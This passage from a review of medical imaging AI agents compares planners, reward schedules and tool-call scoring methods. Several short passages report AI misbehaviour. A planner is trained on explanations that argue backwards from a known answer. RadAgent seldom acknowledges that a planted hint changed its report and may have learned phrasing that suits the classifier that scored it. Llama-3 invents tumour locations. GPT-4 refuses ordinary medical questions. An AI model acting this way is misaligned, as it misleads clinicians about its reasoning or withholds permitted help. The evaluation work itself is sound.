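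However, the training lowered Meissa's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 59.8% to 57.2% in a setup with several cooperating agents. Meissa also has no way to decline an unfamiliar question. Agent One's rule for mammograms is crude by comparison, but it does hand the case to a radiologist.

#### What the written reasoning is worth

A planner trained on recorded reasoning may give an explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. *Med-Agentic* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the model that writes the training examples receives the image, the tool outputs and the correct diagnosis. It is told to argue for that diagnosis as though it had seen only the tool outputs, and to mention no visual detail missing from them. A planner trained on these examples can learn to argue convincingly from the outputs to a diagnosis even when the outputs do not contain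 enough information to support it. The calls and outputs in a trajectory are therefore firmer evidence than the text between them.

### RadAgent: training a planner to check a draft

RadAgent writes reports on chest CT scans. Roschewitz and colleagues gave it ten tools, and its planner, Qwen3-14B, learned how to call them through reinforcement learning. The planner tried sequences of calls, received a score for each, and shifted towards those that scored well.

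| Task | Tools | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a report | CT-Chat, a vision-language model for 3D scans | Text on the whole scan |
| Answer questions | CT-Chat for the whole scan; Gemma 3 27B for single slices | Short text |
| Screen for disease | A classifier based on the CT-CLIP model | Probabilities for 18 conditions |
| Outline structures | One tool for organs; one for fluid around the lungs and heart | Masks |
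| Select slices | Three tools: the largest slice of a mask, several slices through a mask, or evenly spaced slices from the scan | 2D images |
| Adjust contrast | Standard settings for lung, bone, abdomen and the centre of the chest | Clearer images |

#### From draft to checked report

1. CT-Chat drafts a report on the whole scan.
2. The planner works through a checklist of nine areas, including the airways, lungs, heart, bones and any implanted devices. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the list and a radiologist corrected it.
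3. For each item, the planner chooses a question and a tool. If the draft mentions fluid around the lungs, for example, it can outline the fluid, extract the slice where the outline is largest and ask the slice model what it shows.
4. After every call, the planner updates a list of findings. If two tools disagree, its instructions are to call others and go with the majority.
5. Once the planner has enough evidence, it writes the final report from the latest version of the list.

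The majority rule is weakened because the tools are not independent. CT-Chat both writes the draft and answers questions about the whole scan. Yu and colleagues note that it uses the CT-CLIP image encoder, and the disease classifier is also based on CT-CLIP. Three of the tools could therefore miss the same faint nodule for the same reason and outvote the slice model.

#### The training reward

For each training scan, the planner made eight attempts at a report. The algorithm, called GRPO, compared the reward for each attempt with the average of the eight and made the choices in the better attempts more likely. Training ran for 150 steps, with a change of reward after step 90:

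```
Steps 1-90:    R = Q + 0.5 D + 0.5 C + 0.1 S
Steps 91-150:  R = Q + 0.2 D + 0.2 C + 0.1 S + 0.2 J
```

Q is the quality of the report. It is the sum of two F1 scores, so its maximum is 2. An F1 score combines precision (the share of reported findings that are real) with recall (the share of real findings that are in the report). One score covers 18 common conditions, which a text classifier picks out of the report. The other covers all abnormal findings, which a language model matches, with half credit for a finding in the wrong place.

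The remaining terms concern the tools. D is the share of the ten tools that the planner used at least once. C is the share of calls whose output went into the report or a later call. S is the share of calls that ran successfully. J is a language model's grade of how well the planner kept to the checklist and whether the order of calls made sense.

An attempt that used all ten tools instead of five would gain 0.25 in the early phase but only 0.10 in the late one. This encouraged the planner to try unfamiliar tools early, with a weaker incentive to keep calling them later. Roschewitz and colleagues tested both parts of this schedule. The planner stopped following the checklist and made less coherent calls without J, but when J was included from the start, it explored too little and its reports were worse.

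#### Gains over CT-Chat

On the test set of CT-RATE, a collection of chest CT scans from one hospital, RadAgent's macro-F1 was 5.8 points higher than CT-Chat's. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the 18 conditions, weighting rare and common ones equally. The relative gain is 35.4%, so the score rose from only about 16% to about 22%. Micro-F1, which pools all the findings, rose by 5.1 points, from about 27% to 32%. RadAgent clearly improves on the draft, but its reports still contain many errors or omissions.

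Some of the gain came from the tools and checklist alone, since an untrained version of the agent already beat CT-Chat on macro-F1. On scans from a different hospital, the untrained version had a lower micro-F1 than CT-Chat, and RadAgent moved ahead only after training. The classifier that scored the reports in these tests also supplied part of the training reward, so RadAgent may have learned some phrasing that suits the classifier. Scoring by radiologists would show how much of the improvement is clinical.

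The team also tried to mislead both systems on 1,000 scans by adding a false hint about one condition to each request, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification." RadAgent stayed right in 83.7% of the cases it had answered correctly without the hint, and CT-Chat in 58.9% of the cases it had.

When a hint, true or false, changed RadAgent's answer, this was acknowledged in the trajectory or report in at most 37% of cases. When a hint changed CT-Chat's answer, this was never acknowledged. So a doctor who reads RadAgent's trajectory would usually find no sign that a remark in the request had changed the result.

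RadAgent needs far more hardware than a single report model. The team ran it on eight GPUs across two machines, though a hospital could reduce this by switching off tools that the planner rarely uses. The planner is also trained to use a particular set of tools. If a hospital replaces several of them, that training may no longer suit the new set, and the developers may have to repeat the reinforcement learning.

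### Agents that add their own skills

MACRO, the agent that Fan and colleagues compared with MMedAgent on glaucoma, turns its past runs into new tools. Its planner is a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, that was first trained on a stronger model's trajectories. Whenever a run ends in the right diagnosis, the harness stores the steps along with a numerical description of the image. For a new image, it finds the most similar stored images and shows the planner the steps that worked on them.

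The harness also counts how often each sequence of calls recurs in the agent's successful runs. Once a sequence has recurred often enough, it becomes a single new tool, or skill, which is in effect a small fixed workflow. One such skill converts a photograph of the back of the eye to greyscale, outlines the optic disc and the cup within it, and calculates the ratio of their sizes, a key sign of glaucoma.

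Fan and colleagues added MACRO's parts one at a time. On REFUGE2, a public glaucoma dataset, balanced accuracy was 82.8% with neither memory nor skills, 83.9% with memory, 90.6% with both, and 92.7% after a final round of reinforcement learning. On heart ultrasound, balanced accuracy rose from 69.2% to 77.2%. MACRO had little advantage over MedAgent-Pro, an earlier agent that combines several tools but doesn't make its own skills, which scored 90.4% on the glaucoma data and 77.8% on the heart data. On a third dataset, of X-rays with bone erosion, MACRO beat seven specialised classifiers but still missed more than 70% of the erosions.

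The method treats a run as successful if the final diagnosis matches the label. A run that outlined the wrong structure can still pass, and its steps then count towards a new skill. The final round of training does not directly correct this, because it rewards the planner for using any self-made skill, whether or not the diagnosis is right. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or partly correct runs could add poor skills to the library.

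All of this learning used images with known diagnoses. In a hospital, the true diagnosis may arrive months later or not at all. An agent that kept learning there might have to treat a radiologist's approval as proof of success, and would then also learn from any mistakes the radiologist missed as if they were correct.

An agent that keeps adding skills and storing past runs is difficult to validate because it changes after the hospital tests it. Suppose a hospital tests an agent in January, and by March the agent has added five skills and stored 2,000 more runs. The January results describe a planner with fewer tools and different examples in its prompt. Even one newly stored run can change an answer if the next patient's image resembles the one in that run.

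Fan and colleagues suggest treating each skill as a versioned unit that people can audit. A hospital could collect candidate skills without using them, test each one like any other new tool, and release the approved ones with a frozen copy of the memory. Between releases, the agent would behave like an ordinary trained planner.

### Comparing the options

| Planning | Predictability | Unusual cases | Computing cost | Revalidation after a change |
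|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | High: the order of steps is known in advance | Poor, unless a rule passes them to a person | Low: a set number of model runs | Easiest: test the changed part and whatever uses its output |
| Prompted planner | Low to medium: a new model or a reworded prompt can change the calls | Good with a strong model, poor with a weak one | High: many calls to a large model | No retraining, but the full set of test cases has to run again |
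| Trained planner | Medium: the weights stay the same, but calls can still vary | Good if they resemble the training cases, otherwise uncertain | High for training; low to high in use | Hard: a new toolbox may require retraining and then full testing |
| Self-extending agent | Lowest while it is still learning | Possibly the best, but little evidence so far | Training, plus storing and searching past runs | Hardest: every new skill or stored run is a change |

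None of these studies compares all four options with the same tools and cases. In the LesionAgent comparison, a prompted planner did better than a fixed sequence, but the planner was one of the strongest models available. RadAgent shows that training helps a 14-billion-parameter model, but not how much it would help a stronger one.

Developers can also let the planner choose how to gather evidence and then use fixed rules to make the decision, as in LesionAgent. In *MammoSeek* (2026), the planner chooses where to zoom in on a mammogram and gives its own assessment. A separate layer, calibrated on patient outcomes, combines that assessment with scores from image models to decide whether to recall the patient.

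*Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) instead limits how the agent can change a draft report. A trained planner asks questions about the scan, and an editing model proposes changes. If any change cannot be applied, the system returns the original draft. This protects the report from a garbled edit, although the draft may still be wrong.

Roschewitz and colleagues suggest another combination, in which developers use training to find a good sequence of calls and then turn it into a fixed workflow. This would require less computing and give regulators a stable system to assess in a clinical study. Unlike the planner, the workflow could not investigate an odd finding further, so it would need a rule like Agent One's for passing such cases to a radiologist.

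## Scoring tool calls against a reference

Testers usually compare planners by listing the calls that a case requires, running the agent and counting how many of those calls it made. The list can come from clinicians, from the program that generated the question, or from a language model whose draft people then correct. *MedCTA*, for example, uses measures like those below. A model drafts its reference trajectories, technical annotators trim them to the necessary steps, and clinicians check them.

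### The measures

```
Recall            = required calls that ran successfully / required calls
Precision         = required calls that ran successfully / all calls made
Argument accuracy = correct arguments / arguments in the required calls made
Jaccard overlap   = |G ∩ A| / |G ∪ A|
Exact match       = 1 if the tools and their order equal the reference, else 0
Spread            = highest score - lowest score over repeated runs
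```

The Jaccard overlap between the reference tools (G) and the tools the agent used (A) is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A call runs successfully if the tool returns a result without an error, even if the result is wrong. A lower spread is better because it indicates greater consistency.

In the invented liver case, the reference has four calls: segment the March scan, segment the June scan, calculate the change in diameter, and look up RECIST. They have eight arguments in total. Each segmentation needs a scan and a target, the calculation needs two outlines and a type of measurement, and the lookup needs a search term. Four different runs would score as follows:

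| Run | Recall | Precision | Argument accuracy | Jaccard | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up RECIST first instead of last | 4/4 | 4/4 | 8/8 | 3/3 | No |
| Asks for volume instead of diameter | 4/4 | 4/4 | 7/8 | 3/3 | Yes |
| Segments the June scan twice | 4/4 | 4/5 | 8/8 | 3/3 | No |
| Skips the RECIST lookup | 3/4 | 3/3 | 7/7 | 2/3 | No |

The run that looks up RECIST first fails on exact match, although it is as good as the reference. Requesting volume could lead the agent to report progression in a stable patient, but that run loses only one-eighth of the score on one measure. All of these measures count every call or argument equally, regardless of how much harm a mistake could do.

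The Jaccard overlap misses the repeated segmentation because it compares sets. Su and Wang therefore measure repetition separately, as the share of pairs of calls that go to the same tool with very similar inputs (a word overlap above 0.7). This measure might wrongly count the March and June segmentations as a repeat if little besides the month differs. The number of calls is also of little use by itself. In *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026), a benchmark on understanding surgical scenes, successful runs averaged 2.32 calls and failed runs 2.36.

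### An oncology agent scored call by call

Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, describe a cancer agent with GPT-4 as its planner. *Nature Cancer* published the work. The agent has these tools:

| Tool | What GPT-4 sends | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, a segmentation model | A CT or MRI slice and a box around the lesion | An outline and its area |
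| GPT-4 Vision | CT or MRI slices | A written radiology report |
| Three pathology slide models | The location of the patient's slide data | A yes-or-no prediction, with a probability, for a *KRAS* mutation, a *BRAF* mutation or microsatellite instability (a sign of faulty DNA repair) |
| OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations | A gene and its alteration | Drug options and the strength of the evidence |
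| PubMed and Google | A search query | Articles and web pages |
| Calculator | A sum | A number |

The agent first calls whichever tools it chooses, up to ten at a time, and can pass the output of one to the next. For one patient, it ran MedSAM on images from two dates and used the calculator to find that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. After the tool calls, it searches about 6,800 medical documents, including cancer guidelines, and writes an answer with citations. The code forces this search in every run, so the search does not count as a tool choice.

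The 20 test patients were fictional and mostly had cancers of the digestive system, but their images were real. Each case had three or four subtasks on average. A tool call counted as required if the question included an instruction to use that tool or if the answer depended on the tool's output.

Four clinicians with expertise in oncology scored the runs independently. The majority decided, and a tie went to the worse rating. The team had drawn up the required calls and expected answers without seeing the agent's responses. Ferber and colleagues call the evaluation blinded, but only this preparation was blinded, not the scoring.

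The team also tried two open models as planners, with a slightly shorter prompt. All three planners are now several generations old. The counts below for the open models were calculated from the published percentages.

| | GPT-4 | Llama-3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required calls that succeeded | 56 | 25 | 5 |
| Required calls that failed | 0 | 27 | 32 |
| Required calls never made | 8 | 12 | 27 |
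| Unneeded calls that failed | 2 | 62 | Not stated |
| **Recall** | 56/64 = 87.5% | 25/64 = 39.1% | 5/64 = 7.8% |
| **Precision** | 56/58 = 96.6% | 25/114 = 21.9% | Unknown |
| **Overlap, whether or not calls succeeded** | 56/66 = 84.8% | 52/126 = 41.3% | Unknown |

Llama-3 attempted 52 of the 64 required calls, close to GPT-4's 56, but its recall was much lower because more than half of its attempts failed. Ferber and colleagues attribute these failures to missing or incorrect arguments. Llama-3 also did random calculations on meaningless values and made up tumour locations to send to the imaging tools. Mixtral attempted only 37 of the required calls, and 32 of those failed.

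The share of attempted required calls that succeeded (100% for GPT-4, 48% for Llama-3 and 14% for Mixtral) is a rough substitute for argument accuracy, which the team did not measure directly. It probably overstates accuracy, because a call with the wrong image can still run. The precision figures could also be too high, because the scoring scheme has no category for unneeded calls that succeeded, so any such calls are missing from the denominator.

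The estimate of GPT-4's recall is also imprecise because it is based on only 64 required calls. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 94%, and it should be wider because calls for the same patient are not independent. The totals also don't show how many of the 20 patients had a complete set of calls. The eight missed and two unneeded calls could have affected as many as ten patients.

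### From calls to answers

The clinicians split the agent's responses into 245 passages and rated 223 (91.0%) as correct, 16 (6.5%) as wrong and 6 (2.4%) as harmful. A wrong passage might suggest an unnecessary test, while a harmful one might recommend a treatment the patient should not have. The six harmful passages could have affected up to six of the 20 patients, so the risk per patient may be higher than the rate per passage. Of the 257 citations, 194 supported the statement they were attached to, 4 contradicted it and 59 were irrelevant.

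The most quoted result is for completeness. The team listed 109 specific points that good answers should contain across the cases, such as an exact combination of drugs. The agent covered 95 of them (87.2%), while GPT-4 without tools or document retrieval covered 30.3%. The paper's abstract calls this an improvement in decision-making accuracy, and Spieser, Balapour and colleagues (2026) repeat the figures with that description in *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*. But completeness is not the same as accuracy, because an answer could include every expected point and also recommend a harmful treatment.

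The comparison also adds tools and document retrieval together, so it cannot separate their effects. Without them, GPT-4 sometimes replied that it could not solve the case and offered hypothetical answers. Much of the gain probably comes from results that GPT-4 alone could not obtain. That is a real benefit of tools, but it is only limited evidence of how well GPT-4 chose among them.

### What the 87.5% leaves out

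In this study, a call counted as successful even if the tool's output was wrong. Ferber and colleagues had no expert outlines to compare with MedSAM's, so they could not measure its accuracy. Instead, they checked whether the agent reached the right clinical conclusion, for example that the disease had progressed. If a tumour has grown a lot, the agent can reach that conclusion even from an inaccurate outline.

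The agent also measured growth by the area of the outline. Comparing that growth with RECIST's threshold for diameter would be an error, as it would be for volume. For a roughly round tumour, the equivalent threshold for area is a 44% increase. The patient whose tumour area grew by a factor of 2.14 would still exceed it, but a patient with 30% growth in area would not. None of the tool-use counts would detect this error.

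Much of the imaging work also took place before the agent started. A radiologist had chosen the slices, and the case description gave the location of each lesion the agent needed to measure. The slide models normally convert a huge slide image into numerical features, then make a prediction from them. The team ran the slow first step in advance, so GPT-4's calls ran only the second. A hospital's agent would have to run both steps, and could fail on a damaged file or a slide from an unfamiliar scanner. The test slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the public archive also used to train the slide models, so the models may do worse on a hospital's own slides.

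When GPT-4 refused to answer a medical question, the team discarded the run and started again until it complied. This is reasonable in a test of tool choice, but a clinician would experience each refusal as a failure.

### Scoring the order of calls

Ferber and colleagues counted calls without regard to order. RadABench was an early attempt in radiology to score whole sequences of calls. Zheng, Wu and colleagues posted it in December 2024, in *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?*, and have since revised it. Its main test contains 2,200 invented patient records and 24,200 questions. The tools are simulated and always work, so that errors come from the language model.

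The benchmark compares sequences in two ways. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the agent's sequence into the reference. Tool matching accuracy is the share of positions in the reference where the agent called the right type of tool. A small error can sharply lower tool matching accuracy. If the reference is A, B, C, D and the agent calls X, A, B, C, D, the edit distance is 1, but tool matching accuracy is zero because no position matches.

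Zheng and colleagues also measured how often the agent completed the whole chain without a failure. In the 2026 revision, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, since succeeded by newer models, with increasing numbers of irrelevant tools. As the toolbox grew from 12–15 tools to 169, the average edit distance rose only from 0.97 to 1.28, but the share of chains completed fell from 86% to 43%. Edit distance here compares only the types of tool called, so it does not change when the agent sends a tool the wrong file or an earlier step's output in the wrong form. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the fall in completion to such errors.

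### Close matches and wrong answers in DeepTumorVQA

DeepTumorVQA, the abdominal CT benchmark, allows a more direct test of whether matching the reference leads to correct answers. Each of its 42 question types has a fixed reference trajectory. To grade an enlarged spleen, for instance, the agent should look up the criteria, segment the spleen and measure its volume. In the runs below, the tools returned values from expert outlines, so bad measurements cannot explain the errors.

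| Planner and type of question | Jaccard | Exact match | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meissa-4B, measurement | 0.99 | 77.0% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, measurement | 0.70 | 24.4% | 67.5% |
| Meissa-4B, medical reasoning | 0.95 | 24.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, medical reasoning | 0.54 | 3.1% | 48.8% |
| Meissa-4B after training, medical reasoning | Not stated | 87.3% | 61.5% |

On measurement questions, Meissa matched the reference tool calls three times as often as Qwen3.5-9B but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. On medical reasoning, it matched them eight times as often and had almost the same accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that trajectory scores do not strongly predict accuracy, because a planner can reach the right conclusion with extra or reordered calls, or follow the reference and misread the results.

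The last row is for the version of Meissa trained on example trajectories. After training, exact match on medical reasoning rose by 62.6 points to 87.3%, and accuracy rose by 10.9 points to 61.5%. Since more runs matched the reference than reached the right answer, at least 25.8% of runs must have matched it and still ended in a wrong answer. Before training, at least 25.9% of runs reached the right answer without matching the reference.

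An analysis of Qwen3.5-9B's errors suggests how a planner can reach a wrong answer from correct measurements. In 44% of its reasoning failures, it used the wrong threshold or reversed the comparison, for example by diagnosing fatty liver when the ratio of liver to spleen density was above 1 instead of below it. Another 28% were arithmetic mistakes. In most of the rest, it ignored some evidence or picked an answer option that did not fit its own calculation. A model can make any of these errors without lowering its scores for tool calls.

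#### Right answers by a poor route

Low agreement with the reference can still be a useful warning. One question asked how severe a patient's fatty liver was. Untrained Meissa measured the liver's density at 28.4 Hounsfield units (the CT density scale), decided that this was very low and correctly answered "severe" without looking up the criteria. The trained version looked them up, found that severe disease starts below 39 units, and gave the same answer. Chen and colleagues point out that the untrained version would probably go wrong near a boundary, such as the one at 51 units between mild and moderate disease.

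They also fault the untrained version for not measuring the spleen. This criticism is less convincing because the criteria that the trained version retrieved depend only on the liver, so measuring the spleen could not have changed the grade. A score that penalised both omissions equally would treat this harmless omission as seriously as the risky one.

Some lookups in the references are also unnecessary. When Chen and colleagues removed the knowledge tool from Qwen3.5-9B, its accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 52.3% to 47.1%, but its overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.6%. They suggest that the model already knew many of the criteria and had been wasting steps on unnecessary lookups. The rise could be chance, because the test without the tool covered only 1,081 questions and had an overall margin of error of about three points. Still, the test provides no evidence that omitting a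 lookup usually leads to a wrong answer.

### Scoring cases with several valid routes

In the liver case, both segmentations must come before the calculation, but the lookup can happen at any point, so the four calls have eight valid orders. If the reference contains only one of them and the score compares arguments as well as tool names, runs that use the other seven fail even though they are equally good.

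This kind of error is common in general tests of tool use. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four well-known benchmarks, none of them specifically medical. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%). Some of these runs had completed the task by a route the reference did not include, while others had passed without completing it.

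The simplest remedy is to ignore the order of calls. *ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 655 tasks in a working radiology viewer, because a radiologist may reasonably check a scan's details before or after scrolling through it. The planning score is the F1 between the agent's calls and the reference calls, minus 0.05 for each extra call, with a maximum deduction of 0.30. The penalty discourages indiscriminate calls but leaves the agent some room to explore.

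Even when scoring ignored the order of tool calls, comparing them with a single reference worked poorly on ABRA's hardest tasks, which include finding new lesions and writing a full breast MRI report. Of the ten models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest planning score on these tasks (0.20) but the highest score for the final result (0.21). GPT-5.4-nano had the highest planning score (0.56) but scored 0.04 for the result. Maksudov and colleagues attribute the low planning scores to generating the references from templates, and plan to collect trajectories from radiologists instead.

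Testers have several other options:

- **Require only the order that matters.** The calculation must follow both segmentations, while the lookup can come anywhere before the answer.
- **Accept several references.** The run gets the score of the one it matches best. This works if experts can list the reasonable alternatives, such as two suitable segmentation tools.
- **Check what the agent obtained.** In the liver case, software could check that each outline came from the right scan, that both diameters are within an agreed margin of the radiologist's, and that the agent used the right version of RECIST. Any route that produces these results would pass.
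- **Name the calls that fail a run outright.** Opening another patient's record is an example, whatever the final answer.

Checking results is the most practical option for long tasks, because nobody could list every reasonable sequence of tool calls for a task as long as a typical LesionAgent read. Vaghasiya and colleagues built Tool-Veritas, a general benchmark, on this principle. Code checks whether the required changes or results exist, and a language model judges only what code cannot, such as whether the agent explained itself clearly. The language model cannot overrule a failed check. The benchmark's verdicts agreed with the experts' in 95.5% of cases, though this figure comes from the team that built it.

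An agent can still pass a result check by luck, as in the fatty liver case, so the list should include the evidence as well as the answer. Under a stricter rule, a correct answer earns no credit unless the agent also found the supporting evidence in the image.

Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend separate scores for the calls, the task and the final outcome. ABRA also reports separate scores but combines them into a total, weighting planning at 20%, carrying out the calls at 30% and the result at 50%. When the task was to find and outline lesions on real scans, all ten models scored at least 0.89 for carrying out the calls, but none scored above 0.25 for the result. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.00 for the result and still received a total of 0.45. A hospital that saw only the totals might think these agents were mediocre at outlining lesions, when most of them almost never succeeded.

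### Repeating the test

Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so a single run may not be typical. Ferber and colleagues scored one run per case because access to GPT-4 Vision was limited at the time, and Maksudov and colleagues ran each task once per model. Ferber and colleagues also checked tool use on 300 variants of their cases that changed the patient's age, sex and place of origin, and found that performance depended mainly on how many tools a case needed.

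The grader can be unstable too. Vaghasiya and colleagues evaluated the same setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a general benchmark graded by a language model, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. They attribute this 18.9-point spread to the grading. Testers can check for this problem by grading the same saved agent runs several times. If the scores still vary, the grader is causing that variation. The spread also tends to grow with the number of evaluations, so it is only comparable between tests with the same number of evaluations. It is worth reporting the standard deviation as well.

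An agent's average score can stay stable across runs while its results for individual patients vary. If an agent has a 90% chance of making all the required calls for a patient, it has only a 59% chance of doing so in all five independent runs (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Testers should therefore also report the share of cases in which every run succeeded.

People still need to review some runs to find valid ones that the scoring rejects and bad ones that it accepts. The experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit spent 89 hours on 496 tasks, or about 11 minutes per task. At that rate, a hospital could review 200 test cases in about 36 hours of staff time, although cases with medical images would probably take longer.

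## Finding out whether the tools or the planner cause the errors

When an agent gives a wrong answer, the tool may have returned a bad result, the planner may have chosen or used the tool badly, or the harness may have got in the way. To separate these causes, an evaluator has to run the same model on the same cases under different conditions. The basic comparison has three runs:

1. The model answers without tools.
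2. The agent chooses its own tools.
3. The harness names the correct next tool at each step (correct routing), and the model still writes the arguments and the answer.

Run 2 minus run 1 is the net effect of turning the model into an agent, which combines any gains from the tools with any losses from longer prompts and failed calls. Run 3 minus run 2 is the performance lost to poor choices, including stopping too early. Run 3 minus run 1 indicates whether the tools would be worth having if the planner always chose well.

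Two more runs make the comparison more precise. In one, the model works inside the agent harness with every tool switched off. In the other, the harness names the correct tools and also returns correct outputs, such as outlines drawn by experts. The five scores then give these differences:

```
Harness effect         = tools off in the harness - model alone
Net effect of tools    = own choice of tools - tools off in the harness
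Cost of poor choices   = correct routing - own choice of tools
Cost of wrong outputs  = correct routing and outputs - correct routing
Errors still left      = 100% - correct routing and outputs
```

In the invented liver case, correct routing would make the agent look up RECIST, but the segmentation tool could still outline a cyst by mistake. Correct outlines would remove that error. If the agent then reported progression because it had requested volume instead of diameter, the planner would have caused the error.

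These differences are not fixed, because tool and planner errors interact. For example, making a tool's outputs perfect doesn't help an agent that never calls it. The correct tool can also be hard to define. *EATS* points out that a medical neural network, unlike a calculator, can be the best choice for one patient and a poor one for another. If the reference always names the same segmentation model, a failure on an unusual scan could count as a tool error or as a planner error in choosing that tool.

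Only one thing can change between runs. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for earth science agents, removes one obstacle at a time and keeps the model, budget, tools and scoring the same. None of its hints reveals the answer.

The limit on turns alone can greatly change an agent's measured accuracy. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) simulates a consultation with four language models. The one under test plays the doctor, and the others play the patient, report examination and test results, and compare the diagnosis with the correct one. With GPT-4 as the doctor, accuracy was 25% with a limit of 10 turns, 52% with 20 and 43% with 30. Using Mixtral instead of GPT-4 as the patient lowered accuracy from 52% to 46%. The effect of a tool that used up turns, or of a different simulated patient, could therefore be mistaken for a difference in medical ability.

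### MedCTA: the same tasks with and without tools

*MedCTA* comes close to the basic comparison. It tested 18 models on 107 clinician-checked tasks. The agent has five tools: one reads text in an image, one describes the whole image, one describes a single region, one searches saved web results and one does calculations. The reference trajectories have two to four tool calls, 3.1 on average.

The questions do not mention the tools. One came from an existing dataset, where it read "What type of thrombosis is shown in the image?" A language model expanded it into instructions to locate two veins and check each for a clot. People then removed the instructions, which left "Based on the CT image, what type of venous thrombosis is present?"

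This prevents the agent from simply following a list of steps, but the final question is almost the same as the original. MedCTA reports that the original questions usually take a single step to solve. A strong vision-language model may therefore need no tools for many of the tasks. Tools are more clearly useful for other tasks, such as one that asks for the difference between the highest and lowest bars in a chart.

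| Model | No tools | Own choice of tools | Correct routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.7% | 31.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reported | 31.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Not reported | 21.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 23.1% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 25.9% | Not reported |

Only GPT-5.4 has all three scores. It lost 29 points when it worked as an agent, and correct routing recovered 18 of them. The remaining 11-point gap could be due to chance, since the margin of error is about ±13 points if the two runs are treated as separate samples. The 29-point and 18-point differences are too large to be due to chance.

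#### Are the scores comparable?

The no-tool score is not strictly comparable with the others, partly because the marking seems to differ. Every no-tool score corresponds to a whole number of correct tasks out of 107 (65 for GPT-5.4), as do the scores with correct routing, after rounding. The scores for agents that chose their own tools don't correspond to whole numbers (GPT-5.4's 31.54% would be 33.75 tasks), which suggests that those runs allowed partial credit. Without partial credit, the agents' scores would probably be lower and the gap wider, so GPT-5.4 probably does perform better without tools, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

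The models may also have used the images differently. Qwen3-8B accepts only text, so as an agent it could learn about an image only from the tools' output. It still scored 27.8%, less than four points below GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's ability to see images seems to have helped it very little as an agent. Without tools, GPT-5.4 answered directly from the image.

In the run with correct routing, the model may have received more than the name of the next tool. MedCTA states that the model still wrote its own arguments, but also describes the run as replacing the agent's tool selection with a reference trajectory. A full reference trajectory contains correct tool outputs as well as tool names. If the model also received those outputs, the gains of 18 to 35 points reflect better evidence as well as better tool choices.

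Some reference answers may be wrong, which would affect every run. One published example gives "coronal MRI view" as the answer, although its reference trajectory describes a round airway in the middle of the neck. An airway normally looks round in an axial slice and like a long tube in a coronal one.

### Is planning the bottleneck?

MedCTA attributes most of the failures to the controller, which chooses tools, follows the call format and decides when to stop. The gains from correct routing support this, and 99.2% of runs made fewer calls than the reference. But 64.2% of runs had a protocol or interface error. Such an error was the first failure in 58.3% of failed runs, compared with 41.6% for a wrong choice of tool. A planner can choose the right tool and still write the call in a format the harness rejects.

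The differences between models also suggest a problem with the harness, which required models to write their calls as text in a fixed format. GPT-5.4-nano followed the format on 33.9% of steps and the larger GPT-5.4-mini on only 5.4%, yet GPT-5.4-mini scored higher on final answers (28.3% against 20.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero for the arguments in its calls, although it carried out its calls well in ABRA, the benchmark in a radiology viewer. The tasks and measures differ, but a model that can operate a radiology viewer should be able to request a description of an image.

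The thrombosis question shows how these causes can overlap. The correct answer was a clot in the portal vein that extended into the superior mesenteric vein, both in the abdomen. GPT-5.4 added a comment to the arguments of its first call, and the harness rejected the call. A harness that ignored such comments could have run the tool. But GPT-5.4 had called the scan a chest CT in the comment, and it later answered "pulmonary embolism", a clot in the lungs. It might have given the same answer even if the call had worked.

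Format errors do not seem to explain most failures. In an analysis of about 2,000 runs that used a stricter measure of accuracy, 12.1% of runs without format errors ended in a correct answer, compared with 10.7% of all runs. This comparison is weak evidence because a model that answers without calling a tool makes no format errors but also gathers no information. A better test would be to rerun the same cases with a harness that corrects harmless mistakes and returns a clear message for the rest.

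The same analysis gives little evidence that choosing the right tools leads to the right answer. Runs that started with the correct tool succeeded only 8.6% of the time, and the five runs that matched the whole reference sequence all failed. These groups are small, and the agent may have followed the reference more closely on harder tasks.

Correlations calculated from the published scores of the 18 models also show that final accuracy was more closely related to how completely the reasoning covered the necessary findings (about 0.93) than to how often the model picked the correct next tool (about 0.49). This is only limited evidence against the claim that tool choice is the main problem, because a run that covers all the necessary findings has nearly reached the answer. A language model also assigned the reasoning scores, and its ranking for completeness agreed only weakly with that of a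 clinician who scored runs from four of the models.

MedCTA therefore gives good evidence that GPT-5.4 lost accuracy when it acted as an agent in this harness, but not of how much of the loss came from planning. The result may also be out of date, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both have successors. LesionAgent's long reads with the newer Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that the strongest models can follow a tool-call format when the harness suits them.

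### Switching the tools off in the same harness

*How to "train" a surgeon?* tests its agents both with and without tools, which MedCTA does not. The agents answer questions about images from operations, using one tool that outlines regions of an image and another that searches a library of surgical texts, videos and past cases. In five open models, with the prompt and harness kept the same, the tools raised scores for recognising the surgeon's action by 4.6 to 26.2 points and for identifying instruments by 1.4 to 9.7 points. Results for judging safety and surgical skill were mixed.

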